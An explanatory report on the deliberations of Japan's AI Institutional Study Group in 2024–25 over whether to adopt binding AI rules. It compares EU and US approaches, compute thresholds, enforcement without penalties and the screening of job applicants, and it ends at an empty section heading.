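# The debate over binding AI rules in Japan's AI Institutional Study Group

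## What was the study group, and what choice did it face?

The AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) was a panel of fourteen experts that advised the Japanese government on whether AI needed its own law and how strict that law should be. It met seven times between August 2024 and February 2025 under Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. Japan then had no AI law, and its ministries relied on voluntary guidelines and on older laws for particular fields, such as medicine and road vehicles. The European Union had just brought a comprehensive AI law into force, with heavy fines for companies that broke it. The United States had no such law and relied on promises from its largest developers. The group had to work out how far Japan should move towards either approach.

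Public unease gave the government a reason to consider whether AI needed new rules. In their joint interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the study group and its parent council cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. About 77 per cent thought AI needed regulation, which put Japan in the middle of the countries surveyed. Neither figure shows what sort of regulation people had in mind.

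### The panel and its procedure

The AI Strategy Council, the government's senior expert body on AI, created the group in July 2024. Matsuo chaired both. The council sits under a committee on innovation strategy to which every Cabinet minister belongs, so the group's advice had few levels to pass through before reaching the Cabinet. In the founding document, *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), the council gave the group a broad mandate to examine how Japan should design its AI *seido*. The word means "institutions" or "system" and covers guidelines and certification as well as statutes, so a new law was only one option.

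Five of the fourteen members came from universities, among them Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, and Yuko Harayama, who also headed a Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI. Two were practising lawyers, Keiji Tonomura and Shinnosuke Fukuoka. Another five came from business: Fujitsu, the telecoms group NTT, the software and deep-learning associations, and Keidanren, the main federation of large companies. Akiko Murakami, the deputy chair, ran the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had set up that February to develop ways of testing AI. Yuka Kakinuma, from a national association of consumer advisers, was the only consumer representative. No member came from a trade union or a human rights organisation.

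The council closed the meetings to the public in principle. Matsuo had to publish an account of them but could withhold any part, and the Cabinet Office did the secretarial work. The published minutes record members' arguments without naming the speakers. In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objected to the closed discussions and called for an open process with wider participation. One member had asked on the first day for the outline of the debate to be made public.

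After its first meeting, on 2 August 2024, the group heard its 15 outside witnesses in three sessions, on 23 August, 10 September and 12 September. They included Japanese developers such as Preferred Networks, firms that mainly use AI, such as Yamato Transport, and the city of Kobe, which had passed its own AI ordinance. Google, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Meta appeared on the last day. Matsuo had spoken of an interim summary in the autumn, but the group did not meet again until 26 December. By then Shigeru Ishiba had replaced Fumio Kishida as prime minister, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had lost its majority in a general election. The group met twice that day to discuss a draft, the second time jointly with the council. After a public consultation, the two bodies issued the final version on 4 February 2025.

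### Two foreign models

Hard law means legally binding rules, with or without penalties, while soft law covers guidelines, technical standards and codes of conduct that nobody is legally required to follow. Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy, opened the first meeting by saying that Europe and America combined the two, while Japan had so far responded with guidelines. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), she added that Japan now had to reconsider the matter, including whether it needed a law at all.

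The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the day before the group first met. The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk, with heavier duties where the possible harm is greater. It bans systems that threaten people's safety or fundamental rights. Systems that could seriously damage health, safety, democracy or the rule of law count as high-risk. According to the interim report's summary, these must pass an impact assessment and a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before they reach the market. The third tier carries a duty of openness, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves the remaining, minimal-risk systems largely unregulated.

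The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots that can take on many kinds of task. Every provider must write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and disclose information about the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it against deliberate attack, protect it from hackers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale.

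The maximum fine under the Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a 2024 proposal for a Japanese law by Tonomura, Okada and colleagues.

The American model began in July 2023, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other large developers announced voluntary commitments to share information about managing risks, study AI's effects on society and invest in cybersecurity. President Joe Biden added a binding requirement in an executive order on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, a national security law, companies developing potential "dual-use" models (powerful general models that could also pose serious security risks) had to keep the government informed about their training and development. The requirement applied from 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, or from 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence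 data.

The main American threshold was thus ten times the European one. The AI Strategy Team, the government's internal team on AI policy, cited an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in its paper on how to approach AI institutions, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). If the estimate was right, the EU threshold covered a model already in wide use, while the American threshold was well above it. The group also came to disagree over whether computing power is a sensible yardstick at all.

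Team members thought the EU and US approaches were more alike than they were reputed to be. In their view, the EU had set a broad framework in hard law and would fill in the details with technical standards, while the US had started with soft law and added some hard law for developers of the largest models. The EU was most concerned with human rights and the US with national security, but both placed legal duties on the same few companies.

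That common ground ended when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the group's final report. Three days later, he ordered a review of the measures taken under Biden's order. State rules remained, including two laws California had passed in September 2024, SB 942 on the transparency of AI-generated content and AB 2013 on the disclosure of training data.

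Both models have changed again since then. The EU made its first substantive amendment to its Act in July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and to August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models went ahead, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Duties to label deepfakes and identify chatbots took effect the same day, the European Commission announced in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

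Members of the U.S. Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One bipartisan House draft would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Senate negotiators wanted to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI firms and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Biden's order had imposed only a reporting requirement on developers of large models.

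### Japan's starting point

Japan's approach rested on the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024. The guidelines set out ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, for those who develop AI, those who build it into services, and businesses that use it. They are not legally binding. They set goals and let firms decide how to meet them. The ministries planned to keep revising the guidelines as the technology changed, and published an update that November.

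For advanced systems, the ministries drew on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched in May 2023 as chair of the G7. By that December, G7 leaders had endorsed voluntary guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Japan then recruited supporters outside the G7, and by August 2024 the process's "Friends Group" had 53 countries and regions. Any Japanese law would have to fit the international rules Japan had promoted.

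Japan had sector laws as well as the guidelines. A carmaker needs state approval for an automated driving system, and inspectors judge whether the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for. Manufacturers of high-risk medical devices, with or without AI, need the health minister's approval, based on data such as clinical trials. A credit company may use AI to estimate what a customer can repay, but may not use methods that risk unfair discrimination. General criminal law also applies. For example, the ban on creating computer viruses covered a case in which someone used generative AI to make one.

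In their interim report, the group and the council drew up a table of fourteen kinds of AI risk and the existing laws that apply to them. Only one risk had no law listed, the loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across many tasks. Some of the other matches are weak. For a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with a chatbot and takes their own life, the table lists the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention. For false statements by AI, it lists the general rules on contracts and civil wrongs. Such entries show only that a law touches the subject, not that it would prevent the harm. The AI Strategy Team had acknowledged in May 2024 that Japan had no hard law aimed specifically at large-scale or high-risk AI.

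### Binding rules on the table

Proposals to fill that gap predated the study group. In February 2024 five volunteers in an LDP working group outlined a "Basic Act for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Three of them were already advising the government or soon would be. Tonomura and Ikegai joined the study group that summer, and the council's minutes list Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, as a member by May 2024 (he is not Ryutaro Okada, who was in the study group).

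Tonomura and colleagues proposed co-regulation, in which firms manage their own risks and report to a state that monitors them. The government would first designate the developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses, above a certain scale or for certain purposes. A designated developer would then have seven duties:

- test models in especially risky fields, including by simulated attack;
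- share information about risks with other firms and the government;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- let users know when content comes from generative AI;
- publish what its models can and cannot do;
- support research on the risks to society.

This list came from seven of the eight American voluntary commitments. The drafters would have made these promises by leading US firms legally binding, and left companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as AISI. Officials would publish their assessments and could demand corrections, and after a breach or an incident they could enter a company's premises. Financial and criminal penalties would enforce these rules. The drafters did not settle the size of the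 penalties or the harder question of how to measure the "scale" that would trigger designation.

They justified the plan with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the Japanese government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American model, and the developer responds first to the European and American authorities that have legal powers over it. Japan learns less and learns it later, and the damage spreads. In both scenarios Japan lacks information, and fixing that wouldn't require it to restrict what a model may do.

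The AI Strategy Team took a more cautious approach in May. Its paper distinguished AI businesses by role and risk. The team advised against regulating low-risk developers and left high-risk uses, such as medical devices and automated driving, mainly to sector-specific laws. For developers of high-impact models, it suggested considering whether Japan needed a law to supplement the guidelines. If so, the law should set the outline and let a joint public-private body decide the details. Council members supported the paper at their 22 May meeting, according to the minutes (AI戦略会議, 2024). One member said much of the likely criticism would come from vagueness, since nobody had yet defined "high risk".

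Habuka argues that both papers recommended new regulation for large foundation models and that Japan later abandoned this course, "hitting the brakes" by February 2025. The February draft did recommend such regulation, although volunteers wrote it and left its main thresholds blank. The May paper did not, because the team called asking large developers to act "one effective approach" but on legislation only asked whether a law was necessary. The government had made no commitment to regulate that it could later abandon.

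A second CSIS paper, *Norms in New Technological Domains*, argues instead that Japan has kept to soft law throughout and that the LDP's proposal served mainly to spare the country criticism for inadequate legislation. That explains the government's conduct better than it explains the draft, whose scenarios concern economic security and harm inside Japan. It is fairest to say that Japan dropped the option of binding rules. Advisers close to the government had worked it out in some detail and officials had agreed to examine it, but the AI Promotion Act of 2025 left out the proposed penalties.

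The option was still open when the study group first met. One member suggested that the state monitor developers of AI models, who would report regularly on how they manage risk and report serious incidents when they happen. Everyone else would stay under sector laws and guidelines. Even this member wanted any new legislation to be restrained for the time being.

Kishida closed that meeting by calling it the effective start of the debate on whether Japan needed an AI law, and set out four basic principles for it:

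1. Japan should respond to risk and promote innovation together, taking guidelines as the base, adopting measures in proportion to the size of the risk, and ensuring that AI is safe.
2. The system should be flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business.
3. It should work alongside other countries' systems and follow international guidelines.
4. The government should buy and use AI properly itself, since its conduct influences others.

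The study group adopted all four principles as the basis of its discussions. The first came close to settling the issue in advance, because it made guidelines the base and so left anyone who wanted binding duties to show what guidelines could not achieve. But it also called for measures in proportion to risk, which supporters of binding duties could cite in their favor.

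## Would binding rules hold back a country already behind in AI?

Most of the companies that testified in September 2024 preferred guidelines and existing laws to a new AI law. Several warned that binding rules would slow innovation, and Preferred Networks argued that Japan must not fall behind. The figures show that Japan did lag. It is much harder to tell whether rules would have widened the gap, because the witnesses offered opinions but almost no data.

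### How far behind was Japan?

In their interim report, the study group and the AI Strategy Council measured Japan's lag by how widely people and firms used generative AI, using figures from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper. Only 9.1 per cent of individuals in Japan used it, against 56.3 per cent in China, 46.3 per cent in the United States, 39.8 per cent in Britain and 34.6 per cent in Germany. Among Japanese firms, 46.8 per cent used it at work, compared with 84.7 per cent in the United States, 84.4 per cent in China and 72.7 per cent in Germany. The report gives no figure for private investment.

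The government later cited investment figures to justify its 2025 AI bill. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, private AI investment in 2023 was about $67.2 billion in the United States, $7.8 billion in China and $3.8 billion in Britain. Japan came twelfth with about $0.7 billion. Britain attracted five times as much as Japan despite having a smaller economy. According to a later slide by Matsuo, government investment in AI from 2019 to 2023 was about $10 billion in Japan and $329 billion in the United States.

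Use has since risen quickly. The 9.1 per cent was already out of date when the group published it in February 2025. A ministry survey then under way found 26.7 per cent, according to the science journalist Koiwai (小岩井, 2026). The ministry's 2026 white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書*, put the share at 58.8 per cent. Part of that rise came from adding people aged 15 to 19 to the survey. Among those aged 20 and over, the share was 52.2 per cent. The ministry also drew its 1,236 Japanese respondents from an online panel, according to its summary of the white paper, so the figures probably overstate use in the whole population. Among firms, use reached 86.4 per cent in 2025, up from 55.2 per cent in the previous white paper, according to MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026).

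| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use or have used generative AI, fiscal 2023 | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 34.6% |
| People who use or have used generative AI, fiscal 2024 | 26.7% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 59.2% |
| Firms with a policy of using it, fiscal 2024 | 49.7% | 84.8% | 92.8% | 76.4% |
| Firms with a policy of using it, fiscal 2025 | 68.9% | 82.8% | 95.4% | 82.2% |

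In the ministry's latest company survey, Japanese firms were still the least likely among the four countries surveyed to have a policy of using generative AI. But the gap with American firms had shrunk from 35 percentage points to 14 in a year.

The newest investment figure, in Cabinet Office slides from July 2026, is a forecast that AI-related investment, such as spending on data centres, will triple from ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion in 2029. Stanford's index counts different spending, so the forecast does not show whether Japan is closing the gap.

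In a September 2025 lecture on AI policy, Shoji Watanabe blamed Japan's slow AI development on Japanese caution and too little investment, talent and training data, among other things. He blamed slow use on unclear benefits, fear of malfunctions and a shortage of IT staff in the organisations that would use AI. He did not list regulation as a cause of either, and it could hardly have been one, since Japan had no AI law when it fell behind. New rules could still have made the lag worse.

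### The case against new duties

According to the minutes of the 10 September hearing, Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models and industrial AI, said AI was moving too fast for governments to start with strict rules and relax them as the public came to accept the technology. It said a country that fell behind could not catch up (AI制度研究会, 2024).

That claim was too strong. A month earlier, Matsuo had told the group's first meeting that Japan had been a lap behind in developing generative AI but had begun to catch up, and that some of its models outperformed American products in Japanese. The later rise in AI use also counts against the claim, though using AI is much easier than building it.

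Preferred Networks also asked whether Japan had what its lawyers call *rippō jijitsu*, the social conditions that show a law is needed. The company argued that developers already feared for their reputations and customers would avoid unethical products, so the state should step in only where the market failed. When a study group member asked what existing law could not handle, the company said it knew of no specific example.

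At the first meeting, one member had given a possible example: employers were using AI to assess students looking for jobs, without evidence that its predictions were right. The member argued that the privacy law did not cover such inaccurate and opaque judgements. This was a concern about a practice rather than a documented case of harm, but people rejected by an algorithm are unlikely to know enough to document one.

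Cost was a more concrete objection. Preferred Networks said start-ups could not afford heavy disclosure or reporting duties. ABEJA, another Japanese AI company, testified that it doubted disclosure would achieve much, and gave the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It said that testers had no common method or data, so nobody could compare the results, and that large firms such as OpenAI had the know-how. ABEJA wanted a standard that smaller companies could meet. These are good reasons to design duties carefully and to spare small developers, but they are weaker objections to duties that apply only to the largest models.

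The national research institutes raised other concerns in their slides for the August hearing. NICT, which specialises in communications technology, argued that criminals would ignore strict rules, while those rules would weaken the AI that society needed to defend itself. For instance, if developers had to remove all harmful material from their training data, their models could no longer recognise or rebut it. NICT wanted safety checks to vary with the user and the purpose. RIKEN, a general science institute, warned that Japan could fall behind if its rules were stricter than other countries'.

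A member of the group made the same point about the United States, saying that there would be no advantage in developing AI in Japan if its rules were stricter than America's. The member still thought that some measures on national security and cybersecurity were a realistic compromise. At the time, Japan could have imposed a reporting duty without being stricter than the United States, because Biden's order imposed one on developers of the largest models. After Trump revoked the order, almost any national duty on developers, however light, would have been stricter than America's rules.

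The interim report makes one argument specific to Japan. The group and the council wrote that Japanese companies are generally thought to be law-abiding, so a new rule could make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services. They cited no evidence for this. JEITA, the electronics and IT industry association, objected in the public consultation that most generative AI used in Japan came from foreign companies, so the character of Japanese firms was the wrong starting point. The group and the council kept the argument, although they had noted the foreign share elsewhere in the report.

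JEITA's reply works well against one use of the argument. Duties on model developers would fall largely on foreign companies, whose reactions don't depend on Japanese corporate habits. Duties on businesses that use AI would fall mainly on Japanese firms, which might well be too cautious, but they can be too cautious under guidelines as well. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, told the consultation that companies might hold back because it was hard to tell proper from improper uses of AI, and it wanted the government to lead in drawing that line. If firms hesitate because they are uncertain, a clear rule could help them.

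### Could safeguards increase use?

Some participants thought that safety rules would help AI to spread. Kishida told the first meeting that Japan had to make AI safe in order to promote its use and strengthen its development. At the last meeting, another speaker said that a single serious problem could suddenly frighten people away from AI (*AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025).

Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary offered the most detailed proposal at the hearing on 12 September. According to the minutes, it said that people could make the most of AI only because guardrails existed (AI制度研究会, 2024). Its proposal divided the industry into three layers. Companies that offer AI applications would follow existing laws. Developers of very high-risk models would have to notify the government, which would monitor those models. Companies that run the computing infrastructure would need a licence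 and would check that developers had given notice. An infrastructure company can see how much computing a customer uses without looking inside the model, so a developer could not easily avoid the duty to notify.

Microsoft had an interest in this design because it runs such infrastructure and a licensing system can keep smaller competitors out. Still, the proposal shows that a large developer thought a binding duty was compatible with innovation. The company's emphasis had changed by that winter's consultation, in which Microsoft Corporation strongly endorsed Japan's soft-law approach and praised the voluntary guidelines. It also pointed out that Trump had revoked the American order, which its subsidiary had used as the model for the notification duty.

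The main evidence on public trust came from the KPMG survey, which questioned 17,193 people, about 1,000 in each country. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan were confident in existing rules, compared with 30 per cent in the United States, 39 per cent in Germany and 74 per cent in China. Support for regulation varied less, at 77 per cent in Japan and 67, 65 and 56 per cent in the other three countries. With samples of this size, chance would normally shift a result by no more than about three points, far less than the 17-point gap in confidence between Japan and the United States.

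The survey cannot show that a new law would lead more people to use AI. Germans had more confidence in their country's rules than Americans had in theirs, yet fewer Germans used generative AI. A low score also doesn't prove that the law is weak, since respondents may not know what it covers. ABEJA told the group that Japan seemed to have no AI regulation only because the government had not made clear which existing laws applied. If so, official guidance might reassure people as much as a new law would.

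Two other surveys in the interim report are more relevant. One asked 620 people who were undecided about generative AI, or did not want to use it, what would change their minds. Among the most common answers, at about 22 per cent each, were a proper system for monitoring and auditing its use, a way to tell fact from falsehood, and rules on privacy and data leaks. Safeguards might therefore persuade some of these people, but no single one appealed to most of them. In the other survey, 66 per cent of 4,000 people wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against criminal and other misuse of AI. This result supports action against people who misuse AI more than it supports duties on everyone who develops it.

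People have also taken up AI despite their fears. Koiwai (小岩井, 2026) reports that in a Cabinet Office survey of 1,442 AI users in February 2026, about 60 per cent worried about disinformation and a similar share worried about privacy, while about 70 per cent used generative AI at least once a week. The survey left out non-users, so it does not show how many people avoid AI because of such worries.

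At the final meeting, one member argued that innovation and regulation need not conflict, and that where they do, the state's basic duty to protect people's lives, property and rights can outweigh innovation in the short term. On this view, a rule that slows an industry and makes it less competitive may still be right if it prevents a serious enough harm. Someone would still have to show that the harm is likely and that the rule would prevent it, so Preferred Networks' question about the facts still applies.

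### What should a rule attach to?

Much of the disagreement was about what should trigger a legal duty. ABEJA wanted rules for particular uses, because the risk of AI depends on what people do with it. The same model might write advertisements for one company and screen job applicants for another. At the 12 September hearing, Google and Meta also wanted regulators to focus on uses. Google proposed a "hub and spoke" system, in which each sector's regulator applies its own expertise and a central body gathers what the regulators learn. New law would fill only the gaps. Meta argued that a developer should not be held responsible when another company misuses its model. Both firms develop large models, and this approach would leave most of the duties with their customers.

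Rules on how AI is used fit the way Japan already regulates cars and medical devices, but they depend on information from AI developers. The interim report acknowledges that a business that buys a model may not know which risks its developer dealt with. Sector laws can also hold innovation back. Yamato Transport told the September hearing that it could not yet use AI freely in transport and that the sector's laws needed rebuilding. It also feared that too much regulation would make companies design their services within limits set before anyone knew where the technology was going.

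A compute threshold applies regardless of a model's purpose. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token (a small piece of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so a small company can be fairly sure that the duty will not apply to it.

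The sum does not account for data quality. Preferred Networks objected to rules based on model size because developers were coming to value good data above scale. In the consultation, the AI Governance Association, an industry group, warned that such a rule could miss high-risk cases and wanted the law to account for a model's purpose and the sensitivity of its data. Google said risk did not depend on size. NEC wanted the same rules for companies of every size. Salesforce accepted compute as one important factor but expected the EU's figure to change as models improved.

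The case for a compute threshold was mainly practical. Microsoft's subsidiary conceded that small models might one day make compute a poor guide, but thought that for now Japan should use the same measure as the US and Europe. JEITA also wanted Japan to stay consistent with other countries, including on compute. Meta said Japan should have to justify any criteria of its own that it added. The group and the council left the question open, noting that some powerful models did not depend on scale.

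A compute threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for notification than as a measure of danger. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer loses some time on paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake, and it becomes more likely as developers learn to do more with less computing. A regulator could reduce that risk by testing what models can do, but ABEJA had already pointed out that testers lacked an agreed method.

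NTT wanted to base laws on proven harm. It contrasted a "whitelist", which permits only what the rules approve in advance, with a "blacklist", which bans specific things after they have caused damage. Under its proposal, companies would first follow guidelines while the authorities collected cases of harm. Officials would then work out whether the model or its use was at fault, and legislate. The financial group Sumitomo Mitsui also wanted laws based on actual misuse.

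This approach comes closest to meeting Preferred Networks' demand for facts, and it avoids banning things that turn out to be harmless. But the law changes only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable for a new kind of shopping fraud, but much less so for help with a biological weapon, where the first case could be a catastrophe. The approach also needs a reliable supply of cases. NTT suggested collecting them from rights holders through digital platforms, which might work for copyright but would reveal little about a dangerous failure inside a developer's own systems. One member called collecting cases the hardest part of any of the options. Another said that the hearings had produced many examples of responsible use, and that the group also needed to hear about the damage done by irresponsible companies.

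## Could rules be enforced without penalties?

Voluntary guidelines work only on companies that choose to follow them. The AI Strategy Council's minutes for November 2023, AI戦略会議 (2023), list an agenda item on how to secure compliance with the AI Guidelines for Business, five months before the ministries issued them. When Matsuo opened the September 2024 hearings, he reported the members' view that guidelines could be updated quickly but that some companies would not follow them.

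At the first meeting, one member said that when they explained the guidelines to foreign companies, the companies changed the subject on hearing that there was no penalty. The member said that the major companies complied anyway, but feared that conscientious firms would gain nothing from their efforts. The member wanted restraint on hard law for the time being, but thought Japan needed some power to make companies hand over information. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that the companies went on to ignore the guidelines.

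### Reaching foreign companies

Preferred Networks doubted that a Japanese law would help. It told the 10 September hearing that other countries regulated the most advanced models largely for national security, and that foreign companies would not realistically give Japan security information even if the law required it. The company, which develops Japanese models itself, wanted Japan to use more of them.

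In their interim report, the group and the council still wanted any new system to cover foreign companies. Most of the generative AI used in Japan came from abroad and was available to anyone online. A law that imposed duties only on Japanese companies would put them at a disadvantage in their own market. The two bodies therefore proposed considering rules that explicitly included foreign companies, with officials contacting them through a Japanese branch or representative where one existed. That would work for Google or Microsoft but not for a developer with no presence in Japan, one of the cases that had worried Tonomura and colleagues.

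The Japan Association of New Economy feared that foreign rivals would ignore rules that Japanese companies obeyed. In its submission, *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025, misdated 2024), it accepted official inquiries into bad actors but opposed penalties. This does little to address its fear, because a foreign company that ignores a rule can also ignore an inquiry. SoftBank, the telecoms company, warned in the public consultation that some foreign companies would weigh the penalties against the profits and move into legal grey areas. Even a law with fines would not deter such companies if the fines were too small.

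Preferred Networks' objection is strongest for secrets that relate to national security. Companies disclose other information more readily. Google told the 12 September hearing that it already described known risks in its technical reports. According to the minutes by AI制度研究会 (2024), a member said at the fifth meeting that the existence of hard law made a big difference to foreign companies.

Microsoft's plan to license computing infrastructure offered another way to enforce rules on unwilling developers, since the infrastructure company would check that they had notified the government. But a Japanese licence would not cover a model trained in a foreign data centre unless other countries adopted the same scheme.

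### Options short of penalties

At the first meeting, one member proposed co-regulation, in which developers would submit regular reports and incident reports. Another member wanted the group to consider a duty to accept outside audits. Industry worried most about the incident reports. In the consultation, Meta and NTT Data asked what would count as a serious incident. Salesforce pointed out that a company adapting someone else's model may lack the information to find out what went wrong. Bengo4.com, a legal services company, said that the strict duty to report to Japan's privacy regulator had sometimes delayed companies' responses to their customers.

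Microsoft wanted any reporting duty to cover only confirmed incidents, not near misses. This would save work but discard warnings that come before anyone is hurt. Clearer definitions could meet most of these objections, but they would not stop a company from hiding an incident. Without a penalty, the company would risk little by doing so.

Certification would reward good conduct instead of penalizing violations. An independent body would check a company or its AI system, and customers could prefer those that passed. The group and the council suggested incentives for certified firms, which would also address the concern that conscientious companies gain nothing.

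One member objected to certification at the first meeting, saying that AI changed so much faster than other certified products that a certificate would soon be out of date. NTT argued that the criteria would have to vary with each use. Amazon told the consultation that AI auditors had no professional standards and no body to vouch for the quality of their work. The New Economy association said many earlier certification schemes unique to Japan had raised costs or kept start-ups out of the market.

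The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already set out how an organisation should manage AI. Hitachi preferred certification against this kind of standard because it thought independent technical checks on AI would be extremely difficult. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular model is safe. A careless company also does not have to apply for one.

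Disclosure duties would require developers to share what they know about a model's risks, so that other companies could decide how to use it. ABEJA had already questioned whether such disclosures would mean much without common test methods. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, added in the consultation that disclosures could expose trade secrets or weaken security. NTT Data suggested a narrower duty for developers to inform the companies that build services on their models, because those companies must answer to customers. The law would not specify what the service companies tell their users. This would avoid publishing secrets, but the group and the council wanted the necessary information to reach users as well.

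The remaining option was to enforce existing laws more strictly, and many of those laws already carry penalties. One member urged Japan to copy Biden's executive order, which the member said had directed agencies to enforce the law on AI in education and employment. Google thought existing law could handle new risks. The objection was that some ministries took far more interest in AI than others. At the fifth meeting, a member warned that leaving the matter to individual ministries could delay action, and wanted a central body to push them.

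Ministries also cannot enforce requirements that the old laws do not contain. Professor Shishido, a legal scholar at the University of Tokyo, suggested at the August hearing that Japan could add rules on AI to the laws for each field. He argued that a general AI law was bound to regulate too much or too little while people had so little experience using AI and dealing with its problems.

### The argument over penalties

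The group and the council reasoned that penalties make rules more effective because they let the authorities use compulsion. But they also said that penalties may hold back the field they apply to. A rule that affects people's rights must also be clear, so lawmakers need time to settle its scope, which makes the law slow to adapt. Guidelines can change quickly and do less harm to innovation, but the state may have to rely on companies' goodwill.

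They proposed a middle option, a law that sets out companies' duties without punishing a breach. They argued that a statutory duty would by itself have some effect on companies in Japan and abroad. They concluded that the law should regulate only where the state could not expect voluntary efforts to deal with the problem.

They gave no evidence that a duty without a penalty changes what companies do. The story of the foreign companies that lost interest counts against the idea, but it concerned guidelines, and companies may take a statute more seriously. Hiroki Takamura, an expert on technical standards, told the 10 September hearing that companies exist to make a profit but will comply if there is a law. If so, a duty without a penalty could still work on most companies, though it would be least reliable with those that had already ignored the guidelines.

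The argument about precise drafting is also stronger against some penalties than others. A law that punished only a refusal to answer questions after a serious accident would need far less detail than one that punished every failure to manage risk, which would need a long and exact list of duties. Lawmakers would still have to define a serious accident, but companies would want that definition even if the law had no penalties.

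At the fifth meeting, one member gave the more tactical reason that including penalties in the first step would get the debate stuck on the details of each duty. The member preferred to start with a flexible law and consider the next stage once it was in operation. Fumiko Kudo, a member from Osaka University, had raised a related concern in her written opinion for the first meeting, warning that a law written too closely around current models could become ineffective as the technology changed. She suggested leaving details to ministerial orders and technical standards, while keeping enough in the statute to hold officials to its purpose.

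This is a reasonable way to get a first law passed, but it leaves the question of penalties to be decided later. The group and the council called for continued study of the system without setting a date.

Penalties for people who misuse AI were much less controversial. At the joint meeting on 26 December, one member asked for strict legal rules against AI-enabled consumer fraud (*AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024). Fraud is already a crime in Japan, with or without AI. The harder question was whether to punish developers and businesses that carelessly cause harm or do not disclose its causes.

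### An example: screening job applicants

The study group's members several times discussed cases in which an employer uses software to score video interviews, partly by reading emotions from applicants' faces, and rejects someone because of a low score. The outcome in such a case depends heavily on where the applicant lives.

In the EU, AI used in employment falls into the high-risk tier. A member told the December joint meeting that the AI Act also banned, in principle, using emotion-reading technology in workplaces and schools, so the employer would probably have to give up that part of the software. The rest would have to pass checks before it reached the market, although the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. These rules would apply without the applicant having to prove discrimination.

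The United States relied on a mixture of new state laws and older federal ones. At the 12 September hearing, a member noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, had announced that it would enforce existing law when employers used AI. Such enforcement helps applicants who can show that the software discriminates, but offers less to those rejected by software that is equally inaccurate for everyone. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had instructed agencies to enforce the law in this area, but the laws against discrimination remained.

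For Japan, the group and the council listed labour laws, the Civil Code, the privacy law and laws against several kinds of discrimination, including against disabled people. The rejected applicant might have a case if the employer had misused personal data or discriminated on a ground these laws cover. If the software was simply bad at predicting job performance, it is hard to say which duty the employer had broken. The member who had raised this problem at the first meeting wanted measures specific to AI.

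International principles go further. Susumu Hirano, a member from Chuo University, submitted a slide on an OECD principle that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge the result. Japan helped draw up the OECD principles, but they are not binding. A member said in December that Japanese recruiters did not appear to follow this principle.

The group and the council asked the government to find out what was happening and consider countermeasures, including technical ones. That was a sensible start, since nobody had shown how common the practice was or how often the software was wrong. But heavier fines under the existing laws would not help this applicant, because a penalty has to enforce a duty, such as a duty to show that a hiring tool measures what its maker says it does.

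### The public consultation

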